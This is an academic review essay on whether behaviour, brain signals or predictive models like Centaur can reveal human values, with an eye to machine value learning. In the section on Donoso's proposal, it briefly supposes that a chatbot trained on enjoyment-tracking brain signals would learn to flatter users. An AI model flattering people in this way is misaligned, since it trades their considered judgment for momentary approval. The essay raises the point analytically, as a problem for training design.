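Many philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that someone who sincerely thinks she ought to keep a promise must feel at least some motivation to keep it. Adina Roskies argued in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) that patients with vmPFC damage are counterexamples to this view. EVR and patients like him could reason about moral problems as well as other people could, and said the usual things about right and wrong. But they often did not act accordingly, and they lacked the normal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies took this to show that they made correct moral judgments without being motivated by them.

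Some critics deny that the patients make real moral judgments. Someone can call an act wrong and mean only that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. Roskies answered that these patients had learned moral language normally before their injuries and still used it in the same way, so there is no independent reason to think they had lost the concepts. An internalist who rejects their judgments only because the patients lack the motivation is already assuming that internalism is true.

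Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) attacked the other half of the argument. A weak skin response to a disturbing picture doesn't measure someone's motivation to keep her word. EVR couldn't choose a restaurant either, which looks more like a general problem with decisions than indifference to morality. Other internalists, following Michael Smith, claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational, so they can exclude patients who have such severe trouble making decisions. Roskies thinks this defense makes internalism trivial if "practically rational" just means doing what one judges best.

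The later experiments weaken both of Roskies's premises. Koenigs and colleagues found that patients' judgments differ from other people's in difficult dilemmas, and other studies found that patients give less weight to intentions. Their motivation isn't simply missing, since they sometimes cooperate more than healthy people do. The patients are therefore less decisive evidence against internalism than they seemed in 2003. But their abnormal judgments mostly concern unusual cases, and Roskies needs only one ordinary judgment that fails to motivate.

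A better test would measure a judgment and the motivation to act on it in the same person at the same time. Researchers could ask trustees with vmPFC damage whether keeping all the money would be wrong, then record the path of the computer mouse as they choose. If a trustee sincerely called it wrong but moved straight to the button that kept the money, round after round, Roskies would have a much stronger case. If the path bent towards the other button, the judgment might still have motivated the trustee to some degree.

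## Can brain signals show what people value when their choices do not?

A trustee who says it is wrong to keep the money, and then keeps it, may value honesty but give in to temptation, or may value the money and say what she thinks others want to hear. Engineers who want a machine to infer values from behaviour face this ambiguity with everyone the machine observes. Some researchers hope brain signals could resolve it.

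### Eight slices of cake in ten

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour leaves a person's preferences deeply ambiguous. They divide a person into a reward function, which states how much each action in each situation is worth to her, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A machine has to infer both parts from her behaviour alone.

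Suppose a café offers a woman cake or fruit on ten visits, and she takes the cake on eight. Let Δ be how much more she values cake than fruit, so that it is negative if she prefers fruit. Researchers in value learning often assume the same kind of noisy choice as in the snack example:

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

This gives 80% when βΔ is about 1.39. If Δ is 1 and β is 1.39, she loves cake and occasionally makes a mistake. But if Δ is −1 and β is −1.39, the product is the same, and she dislikes cake and tends to choose what she likes less. She could also have no goal at all, or never make a mistake.

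| What she values | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks the better option, with some errors | Cake every time |
| Fruit | Picks the worse option, with some errors | Fruit every time |
| Neither | Follows a fixed habit that produces cake 80% of the time | It makes no difference |
| Whatever she took on each visit | Never errs | Cake on those eight visits, fruit on the other two |

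Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, and prove that any reward function still fits her behaviour given a suitable planner, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always output what she actually does. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. A planner that reliably picks the worse option could make a woman who hates cake say that she loves it.

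Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. If a person is perfectly rational, a machine can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by observing her in enough different environments, but it can't do this if she might be irrational in some unknown way.

Suppose the right dessert is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If she hates cake, a machine that always brings it loses 2 on every visit compared with bringing the right dessert. Choosing by coin toss would limit the average loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem of this kind. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the machine's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

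### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. The explanation that she has no goal contains little else, so no other explanation can be much shorter. The explanation that reverses her values is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it adds just two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner.

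The sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. An explanation of what those people really valued would have to include how far the digits distorted each price, and why the distortion seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Some of this information isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently. People also disagree about whether certain choices between gambles are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture, supported partly by the long failure to find a simple way to separate values from errors.

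Simplicity may still help. In the standard method of converting program length to probability, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs added ten digits, the woman would be about a thousand times as likely to love cake and err as to hate it and choose badly. But by the same method, the explanation that she has no goal is more probable than either. One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but the designer would need to know in advance which explanation is sensible.

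Someone who only wants to predict her behaviour can ignore all this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, notes that if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and both are equally useful for prediction. But the choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to give her what she values, because the right dessert depends on which explanation is correct.

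People often agree in their judgments of what others want and when others make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. A machine would also need some of these assumptions. The assumption that people err only at random is too strong, since many errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts by assuming random errors and then adapts its model of the planner to the systematic ones.

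### How a signal came to be labelled "value"

A brain scan records something other than a choice, but researchers rely on people's past choices and ratings to interpret it. Suppose the woman's vmPFC is more active when she sees cake than when she sees fruit. Many researchers would take this as evidence that she values cake more. They link the vmPFC with value because, in earlier studies, its activity rose with what people chose, rated highly or paid for. Those studies assumed that people mostly choose what they value. If every participant had instead chosen what they valued less, the scans would have looked the same, and researchers would now use the word "value" for a signal that rises as value falls.

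The one-line proof still holds when we add brain scans. We can imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs all of the woman's choices and all of her brain activity. Nobody believes in such a planner, but we reject it because of what we assume about how brains relate to values, and that assumption doesn't come from the scan alone.

The economist Douglas Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, described the same circle for well-being. Researchers classify a type of brain activity as pleasurable because people choose the things that evoke it, or because they report pleasure at the time. Some then cite the agreement between self-reports, bodily measures and brain activity as proof that these measure well-being. Bernheim objects that the agreement shows only that they have something in common. He writes the problem as two equations:

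*u* = *V*(*s*, *E*),

*h* = *R*(*u*, *s*, *E*).

*E* stands for a person's circumstances, *s* for her brain signals, *u* for her well-being and *h* for the happiness she reports. Researchers can observe *E*, *h* and part of *s*, but not *u* or the functions *V* and *R*. Some *V* and *R* will fit the data whatever well-being we assign to each set of circumstances. If we assumed that reports depend only on well-being and always rise with it, we could use reports alone to rank circumstances by well-being, without brain scans. Bernheim thinks this assumption is untenable, because people decide for themselves what "five out of seven" means, and may use the middle of the scale for whatever is typical in their lives.

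Hayden and Niv's difficulty in telling value from preference in single neurons is a close relative of this problem.

Even correctly labelled signals would still have to be combined. Suppose cake evokes a signal of 8 today and 2 tomorrow, while fruit evokes 5 and 6. Fruit scores higher if both days count equally, but cake does if today's 8 already includes what the woman expects to feel tomorrow. Bernheim sees no way to settle from neural evidence how signals should be added up over time or across brain regions. Researchers might also miss important signals that are hard to measure, and so give physical sensations more weight than abstract emotions. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) reports a related complaint by the philosopher Fumagalli. Economists already had two notions of utility, one based on what people choose and one on what they experience, and Fumagalli argues that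 the neural notion added more room for interpretation without clarifying either.

### Assumptions that would break the circle

A researcher can avoid this circularity by deciding in advance that certain choices reveal what a person values. Suppose the woman makes fifty other choices between foods when she is rested and unhurried, and stands by them afterwards. A signal in her brain averages 10 for the foods she picks and 2 for those she rejects. A 9 for cake would then suggest that she took fruit on two visits by mistake, while a 2 would suggest that she took the eight slices out of habit.

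This inference makes the normative assumption that her unhurried choices reflect her values. It also assumes that the signal has the same meaning for cake as for the other foods, and that attention or arousal doesn't produce it. Finally, it assumes that her errors arise after the signal, for instance when habit overrides it. If the signal itself is mistaken, a strong response to cake reflects that mistake. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by varying attention separately from value, or by stimulating the region to see whether choices change. These experiments can't test whether unhurried choices are the right ones to trust.

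A signal calibrated on food may also fail to measure other values. Petracca notes that decisions based on moral values may not involve the OFC at all. If so, a value signal that works for snacks would not show why a trustee kept her promise.

Brain data can also help break the circle without measuring value, by showing which choices to set aside. Bernheim and his collaborator Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. By this standard, neither cake nor fruit is better for the woman in the café, because she sometimes takes each. Suppose she took the fruit only on two evenings when it was too dark to see the cake. Bernheim and Rangel would set those choices aside as uninformed. Cake would then count as better. A scan showing that her brain had failed to process the sight of the cake would be just as good a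 reason to set them aside.

Their main application is addiction. The brain's dopamine system learns to forecast rewards from cues, and adjusts the forecasts when a reward is surprising. Suppose a drink is worth 10 and each one moves the forecast halfway towards that, like the child's stored value of pushing in the trolley example. The forecast would normally settle at 10. But addictive substances also trigger the surprise signal directly. If alcohol keeps that signal at 4 or above, the forecast goes from 5 to 7.5, 9.5, 11.5 and 13.5, and keeps rising, although the drink is still worth 10.

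A recovering alcoholic might drink whenever he is with other drinkers, but at other times gladly commit himself not to. Bernheim and Rangel trust the commitment, because the company of drinkers is a cue that makes him overestimate how much he will enjoy drinking. The brain evidence only has to show that he misjudged this fact. The reason to favor his commitment is then the principle that informed choices deserve respect.

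The argument depends on what dopamine does. If it produces "wanting" without any forecast, as Berridge's work suggests it can, the man may know exactly how little he will enjoy the drink and take it anyway. Anyone who wanted to discount his choice would then need a reason other than that he was misinformed.

### Do economists need brains?

Economists disagree about whether brain data can bear on preferences. As Bernheim reports, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2004 that economics needs such data. Economists used to treat a firm as a black box that turns labour and capital into goods, and later learned a great deal by studying how owners hire and control workers. Camerer and his colleagues expected studying the consumer's mind to be similarly useful. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that standard economic theories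 make claims only about choices, so evidence about the brain has no bearing on them.

The two sides partly mean different things by "preference". If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, then the woman who loves cake and the woman who hates it have the same preferences when they make the same choices, and a brain scan could not reveal a difference. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't help a waiter who wants to know which dessert would be good for each woman.

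Bernheim takes a middle position. He agrees with the sceptics that predicting a choice from brain activity during the decision is often useless to an economist. Someone watching shoppers reach for cartons could predict almost perfectly who will buy milk, but an economist wants to know how purchases depend on prices, taxes and incomes. The reaching and the brain activity both come too late in the process to show that.

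Bernheim also doubts most claims to have tested economic theories with brain scans. In one study he discusses, immediate rewards activated partly different brain regions from delayed ones, and some readers took this as support for a theory that people's choices are inconsistent over time. He compares the brain to a computer program. A programmer could write separate subroutines to evaluate immediate and delayed rewards and still make the program's choices consistent, or write a single subroutine that makes them inconsistent. The fact that separate regions are active therefore doesn't show whether people's choices are consistent.

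Bernheim thinks brain data could help with some ordinary economic problems. People who like to save may seek out employers with a retirement plan, so simply comparing workers with and without one can exaggerate how much the plan increases saving. If researchers found a neural marker of patience, an economist could compare equally patient workers. The absence of a response could also be informative, because if a trustee's brain did not register the sums of money at all, her choice could not depend on them. But imaging often misses real responses, so it would be hard to show that there was none. Bernheim's most ambitious suggestion is to use brain activity to estimate choices that people never get to make.

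### Predicting choices without observing them

Consumers don't choose whether an oil spill happens, so economists who want to put a price on the damage tend to ask hypothetical questions. But what people say they would do can differ widely from what they do, as Berns and colleagues found when they offered real money. Bernheim proposes scanning people's brains while they consider a prospect without choosing, using real choices in other situations to learn how brain responses relate to choices, and then applying that relationship where no choice is possible.

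*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) investigated whether this could work. Camerer is also an author, so the project brought together an optimist and a moderate from the earlier dispute. Bernheim had already described an experiment by Jezewski and colleagues in which people looked at a small number of simple items without expecting to choose among them. He reports that their brain responses accurately predicted which item they later picked from any subset. The surprise matters because people who know they will have to choose may make up their minds in the scanner, and the researcher would then be recording a decision.

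Bernheim thought the method might do worse with many options, unfamiliar products or complicated descriptions, and that under some conditions the responses might match people's hypothetical choices better than their real ones. An oil spill is both unfamiliar and complicated, so economists would be relying on the method where it is least certain to work.

Accuracy can be modest even for simple choices. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used patterns of brain activity to predict which of two food packages people chose. Their best result was 61.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance, and the best of several results tends to overstate a method's accuracy.

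The striatum was more active for preferred packages, as we would expect if it signalled value. But the predictions came from patterns in the superior frontal gyrus, which earlier work had linked with healthy food choices, and the middle occipital gyrus, which processes vision. A pattern in a visual area could predict preferences because it reflects the colours on a package, and shoppers may prefer certain colours. Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found a value signal.

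Chance is often too easy a baseline for judging predictions from brain scans. Someone who always guesses that the woman in the café will take the cake is right 80% of the time without a scanner. A scan is worth its cost only if it improves on the best forecast from her past choices and her own answers.

Even perfect prediction of her choices would not identify her values. It would give the machine a complete account of her behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed it already had. The method Smith and colleagues investigated can fill in missing choices, but it cannot show which of her choices were mistakes.

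### From a few scans to a crowd

Predicting what a crowd will choose can be easier than predicting what one person will choose, because individual errors may cancel out. Suppose a scan of one shopper identifies the more popular of two packages 61% of the time. If the errors of 31 shoppers were independent, a majority vote of their scans would identify it about 90% of the time. But if a bright package excites everyone's visual cortex and few people buy it, the scans share the same error, and adding more won't remove it. The people scanned also have to resemble the shop's customers.

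Bernheim describes a proposal of this kind from Rangel, in which researchers would measure the brain states of a sample of traders at the start of the day, predict how cautiously they will trade, and use the results to forecast short-term movements of the stock market. A sceptic could object that anything that could change the whole market's mood, such as a news report, can be observed without a scanner. Bernheim replies that the same report may cause more or less anxiety depending on what traders had expected, and that expectations are hard to measure.

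This was a proposal, and testing it would mean comparing its forecasts with those made from news and prices, or from asking the same traders how anxious they feel. A forecast that passed this test would be valuable to an investor, but an engineer would learn less from it about what people value, because traders can all rush to sell and regret it the next day.

### Brain signals as feedback for machines

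Engineers have also used brain signals to train machines. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) cites experiments in which neural data improved performance on tasks such as recognising images or moving a robot. These include work on reinforcement learning by Iturrate and colleagues from 2010.

A machine can get feedback from people through electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. When people see a mistake, these voltages change in a characteristic way within a fraction of a second. A computer can learn to detect this change from examples in which the experimenter knows whether the machine made a mistake. The machine then treats each detection as a penalty and makes the penalised move less often.

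The detector need not be very accurate. Suppose it registers an error after 80% of wrong moves and 20% of right ones, and a robot makes 10 wrong moves in 100. The robot then receives 8 correct penalties and 18 false ones. It can still learn over many attempts, because a wrong move is four times as likely to be penalized as a right one.

The circularity causes little trouble here because the experimenter chose the target and can check whether the robot reached it without using brain signals. For the same reason, the signal is evidence of whether the robot missed the target, but not of whether the target was worth reaching.

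Donoso proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, partly on brain data. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Donoso argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things. His "reinforcement learning from human brain" would add neural signals to the training, and a companion method would do something similar for step-by-step reasoning. Because brain data are scarce and expensive, he would combine them with ordinary data and use them only for the most valuable steps. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company.

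His main argument is that everything people say or do originates in their brains, so brain activity must contain information that never shows in their actions, and a scan could pick up some of it. That seems right, but a trainer who wants to use this information as feedback has to know which patterns indicate approval. If the trainer learns this by matching scans to ratings, the scans can at best make the ratings more precise. Where a scan and a rating conflict, the trainer needs a reason to trust the scan. Bernheim would not overrule a person who always chose one option, however and whenever it was presented, even if a neural measure clearly pointed to the other. He would assume the measure had missed something she cared about.

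He also imagines a malevolent authority that exploits everyone while secretly attaching them to a machine that reproduces the brain activity of a long and satisfying life. Almost everyone finds this prospect abhorrent, although a neural measure of well-being would rate it highly. A more ordinary problem is that a chatbot trained on brain signals would learn to flatter if those signals tracked enjoyment, since people may enjoy a flattering answer and still judge it to be bad. To prevent that, the developers would have to decide that the judgment matters more than the enjoyment, and they could have learned the judgment by asking people.

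## Can a model that predicts human judgments replace knowledge of the mechanism?

Developers who can learn people's judgments by asking may not need to know how people reach them. Suppose a system could predict what people would call right or wrong in any situation a machine might face. An engineer could then have the machine follow those predictions. In Marr's terms, she would have the mapping from situations to verdicts and wouldn't need to know the algorithm or the neurons that implement it. She would still have to distinguish people's values from their mistakes, but she could build the predictor without research on valuation, moral judgment or emotion.

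### Ten million choices as training data

The best-known attempt at a general predictor of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as plain text. In a typical line, the participant chooses slot machine C and loses eight points. The researchers then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this text. They kept its original parameters fixed and adjusted only new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, so that the model predicted the participants' choices better.

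The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, they took the probability *p* that the model gave to the option the person chose, then averaged −ln *p* over all choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available.

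The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. The researchers fitted each specialised model to all participants at once, but psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur's input includes everything a participant has done so far, so it can adapt to that person. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), tested Centaur without this history in one experiment on gambles and one on delayed rewards. Centaur then did about as well as the specialised models, so its advantage in those two experiments came from the person's earlier choices.

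An engineer cares most about situations that are missing from the training data, and Binz and colleagues tested several.

| New task | What had changed | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt on magic carpets | The story (the training data had spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | The structure (similar training tasks had two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
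| Logic questions from a law school test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Six further tests included moral decisions from the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur captured people's behaviour in all six, while smaller models and models without the extra training did not do so consistently. A Helmholtz Munich press release, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, lists moral dilemmas among the training data, but according to the paper, the researchers kept the moral task out of that data. If they did, the Moral Machine result is the one that bears most directly on value judgments. However, it covers only one kind of dilemma, and most of the training data come from tasks about learning and decision-making, such as choosing between slot machines.

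### What the brain scans add

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with fMRI data from 94 people who each made 300 choices. They used the numbers that the model computes internally before each choice and after each outcome to predict activity in every brain region. Centaur's numbers consistently predicted this activity better than Llama's, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. In a second comparison, with five people who read 1,000 sentences, Centaur's extra training raised the correlation by only about 0.007.

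These results are weak evidence that Centaur and people choose in the same way. Its predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with that hand. The 2024 version suggests that this accuracy may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. A model that can predict which button someone will press should help to predict activity in the area that moves their finger, however the model makes its prediction. Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama did in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, but activity there depends on rewards, which are part of the text Centaur reads.

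### Critics of the explanation and critics of the predictions

Several critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the dispute to the idea that a model which reproduces people's behaviour must share something with the mechanisms behind that behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that a model might behave like a person under every manipulation and still teach psychologists nothing.

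Binz and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They present Centaur as a tool for developing theories and say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition. They also suggest examining its internal representations for hypotheses to test on people. According to Orr and colleagues, Binz's group made a bolder claim in 2024 and softened it on publication.

An engineer who only wants predictions can ignore this dispute, but she has more reason to worry that the predictions will fail in new situations. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions,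 replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the keys that participants had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four in the third. It did best with the original text, so it was using some of the context. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

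That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden, and a reader could work out most of the task from the record of each round, which states how many points they won or missed. And if the record shows people pressing various keys, a sensible predictor should disregard an instruction to press only J. The third condition is harder to explain away, because only the pattern of repeated and alternating keys remains. But the specialised models are sometimes easy to beat. Participants in the gardening task accept or reject each tree, so a coin toss would score 0.69 (lower is better), and the specialised model scores 0.91 in the 2024 version.

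Other tests concern human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it. Both findings can be true, because a model can predict when people will be slow without being slow itself. But forgetting and running out of time affect people's judgments. A model without these limits has to learn their effects from examples, so it may go wrong in situations the examples don't cover.

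### Predicting the next choice and choosing alone

Namazova and colleagues distinguish two tests of a model. In one, the model is given everything a person has done so far and predicts her next choice, while in the other it plays the whole game itself. Suppose a participant presses the left button 55 times and then, because the rewards have changed, presses the right button 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last press correctly predicts 98 of the 99 presses after the first. If it plays alone and starts on the left, it presses left all 100 times.

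The researchers ran both tests on a task of this kind, in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 rounds. They used choices generated by a standard learning model instead of data from people. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama's adaptation was closer to the learning model's. Centaur also made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting task from outside its training data.

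Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reached a more favourable conclusion. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and both explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues simulated the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Matching people's average score evidently doesn't guarantee matching the pattern that the game was designed to reveal.

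If a machine checks with people at every step, their answers keep correcting its predictions, as in the first test, but if it acts alone for a long time, its mistakes can build up, as in the second. Namazova and colleagues would still accept a simulator of people that doesn't model the underlying mechanism, provided its behaviour matched people's. They point out that AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins without modelling how proteins fold.

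### From an opaque model to a readable equation

Other researchers look for models small enough for a person to understand. Some train recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one choice to the next, with so few internal units that a person can chart all of that information. Others use programs to search for short equations that fit the choices. Binz and colleagues combined this kind of search with Centaur.

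They started with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. The experts differed in how often they were right, and each rating was either positive (1) or not (0). The original study had considered three strategies, each of which multiplies the ratings by a set of weights and adds them up. The strategies give the following results for one of the problems.

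| Expert's accuracy | Product A | Product B | Weighted sum | Equal weights | Take the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Total for A | | | 1.5 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Total for B | | | 2.1 | 3 | 0.875 |

The first two strategies favour B. Take-the-best favours A, because its weights let the most accurate expert outvote all the others.

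The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, to explain each participant's choices. One explanation combined two known strategies. In it, the participant counts the positive ratings and, if the products tie, follows the most accurate expert. The researchers wrote this rule as an equation, and it fitted the choices better than the three original strategies. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, the equation scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. Some of the choices that the equation missed were therefore predictable.

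Next, the researchers inspected the ten choices where Centaur did better than the equation by the widest margin. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more accurate expert, like product A in the table. The rule was too strict, so they replaced it with a mixture:

weight = σ × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − σ) × (equal weight).

With a σ of 0.9, the four weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. Product A gets about 1.21 and product B about 1.09, so the equation now correctly predicts the participant's preference for A. The new equation fits on one line and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

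Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine simple strategies instead of computing a weighted sum. But the mixture is a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. That it did better than one particular set of weights doesn't rule out that people add up weighted ratings. Someone who blends two strategies would make the same choices as someone who trusts the best expert much more than the rest. So even a short equation that fits well can fail to identify the mechanism, though it has the advantage over Centaur that anyone can see this problem by reading it.

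### Two models that agree until someone reads a letter

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 judgments about carers who help elderly people with their money. She fits two models, both of the form

P(people call the act wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*x* − 0.5))).

In the consent model, *x* is 1 if the elderly person did not agree to the act and 0 if he did. In the harm model, *x* is 1 if he ended up worse off and 0 if he didn't. Across all 10,000 cases, carers did harm whenever they acted without consent, and only then. In a new case, a carer secretly reads a man's letters and stops a payment to a swindler.

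| Case | Consent | Worse off | Consent model | Harm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer takes money from his wallet | No | Yes | 88% | 88% |
| Carer pays a bill at his request | Yes | No | 12% | 12% |
| Carer reads his letters and stops the swindler | No | No | 88% | 12% |

Holding back a tenth of the old cases for testing wouldn't help the engineer, because both models would get exactly the same score.

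Knowledge of the mechanism could help her choose between them using only the old cases. Researchers could hide the facts of each case behind boxes on a screen and record which boxes people open before they answer. If most people open the box about consent and give their verdict without looking at the outcome, the outcome can't have produced their verdict. The consent model would then be the better choice for the letters, though not a certain one, because people might look at the outcome when a case strikes them as unusual.

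### Teaching a machine which acts are alike

Any prediction about a new case depends on which old cases the predictor treats as similar. Reading the letters, for example, resembles theft in one way and a rescue in another. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) investigates whether a machine learns people's values faster, and does less harm while learning, if it treats the same things as similar that people do.

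Researchers wrote descriptions of 50 acts, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Twenty people rated how ethical each act was from 0 to 100, and 200 others rated how similar pairs of acts were. A learning program then repeatedly chose one of ten acts and received a reward close to that act's average ethical rating. It used the rewards from acts it had tried to estimate the value of similar acts it hadn't. Suppose it has received 10 for refusing to pay for the taxi and 90 for collecting a raffle prize. If stealing a quarter has a similarity of 80 to the first and 20 to the second, a weighted average gives (80 × 10 + 20 × 90) / 100 = 26, and the program avoids stealing. With similarities of 40 and 60, the estimate would be 58, and the program might try it.

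The program took its similarities from 19 language models in turn. It tended to earn more reward and choose fewer immoral acts when a model's similarities were closer to people's, but the rank correlations were weak (0.24 and −0.31). When Wynn and colleagues instead corrupted the human ratings by varying amounts, the correlations strengthened to 0.89 and −0.89. The program did better with the intact human ratings than with any language model's similarities. GPT-4 came closest to people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.15, yet the program learned well from it, so agreement with people's similarities is not the only thing that helps.

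The benefit could also have a simpler explanation. People may call two acts similar because both are wrong, in which case the similarity ratings already contain the values that the program is supposed to learn. This was true by design in a preliminary experiment with invented acts, where Wynn and colleagues computed each similarity from the difference between two moral scores. For the human ratings, they could remove the part of similarity that the ethical ratings explain and check whether the rest still helps. If it does, the program would have learned values faster because of a fact about how people represent acts, which belongs to Marr's middle level.

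### Ranking 140 moral statements

A model can also match people's judgments of each value separately and still rank the values differently. It might rate both consent and protection from fraud as very important, as most people would, yet give the opposite verdict on the letters. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, therefore made people and language models rank values against each other. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with room for only eight statements in the top column. Twelve language models from four families ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two settings for the randomness of their output.

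The human sorts fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8), and Liberty and Accountability (5). They then compared how people and models arranged the statements relative to one another. The model families differed considerably, and changing the prompt's wording affected the results. Some models resembled people overall but diverged from them on particular groups of values, which the overall score alone would not reveal.

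A weakness of the comparison is that it derives the human structure from differences between people, but each language model's structure from differences between that model's own repeated rankings. A model that gave the same ranking every time would have no structure to measure, however sensible the ranking was. Zheng and colleagues mark such cases as undefined and use a simpler score for them. They also treat the 35 people as a reference for this one test, not as a standard for humanity.

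### Asking people instead

The strongest argument for the shortcut is that the engineer could ask people about the letters. She knows which question to ask because she can see where her two models disagree, and 20 answers would probably settle it. Any difference between mechanisms that affects people's judgments must show up in some case, and she can collect judgments about it. A difference that never affects a judgment doesn't matter to someone who only wants the judgments. Recording which boxes people open is also data collection. And what researchers learn about the mechanism in familiar cases may not hold in strange ones, so they would have to check those anyway.

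This argument is sound in principle, but it works only if the engineer can ask enough questions and knows which to ask. If 30 yes-or-no facts could matter to a judgment, there are more than a billion possible combinations, and ten million judgments would cover less than 1% of them. Any predictor's output for the rest depends on assumptions about which facts matter and how they combine. The engineer thought to ask about the letters because she had two readable models that disagreed. With a single opaque model, she might never have noticed that consent and harm always went together in her data.

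Such assumptions can come from research on mechanisms or from the text that a language model learns from. To compare these sources, researchers could train two predictors on the same judgments and also give one of them a record of which facts people looked at. A separate group would choose the test cases without seeing either predictor. The engineer could do without the record if it didn't improve the predictions, or if spending the same money on more judgments improved them just as much.

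## Does the cause of a value judgment bear on whether it is correct?

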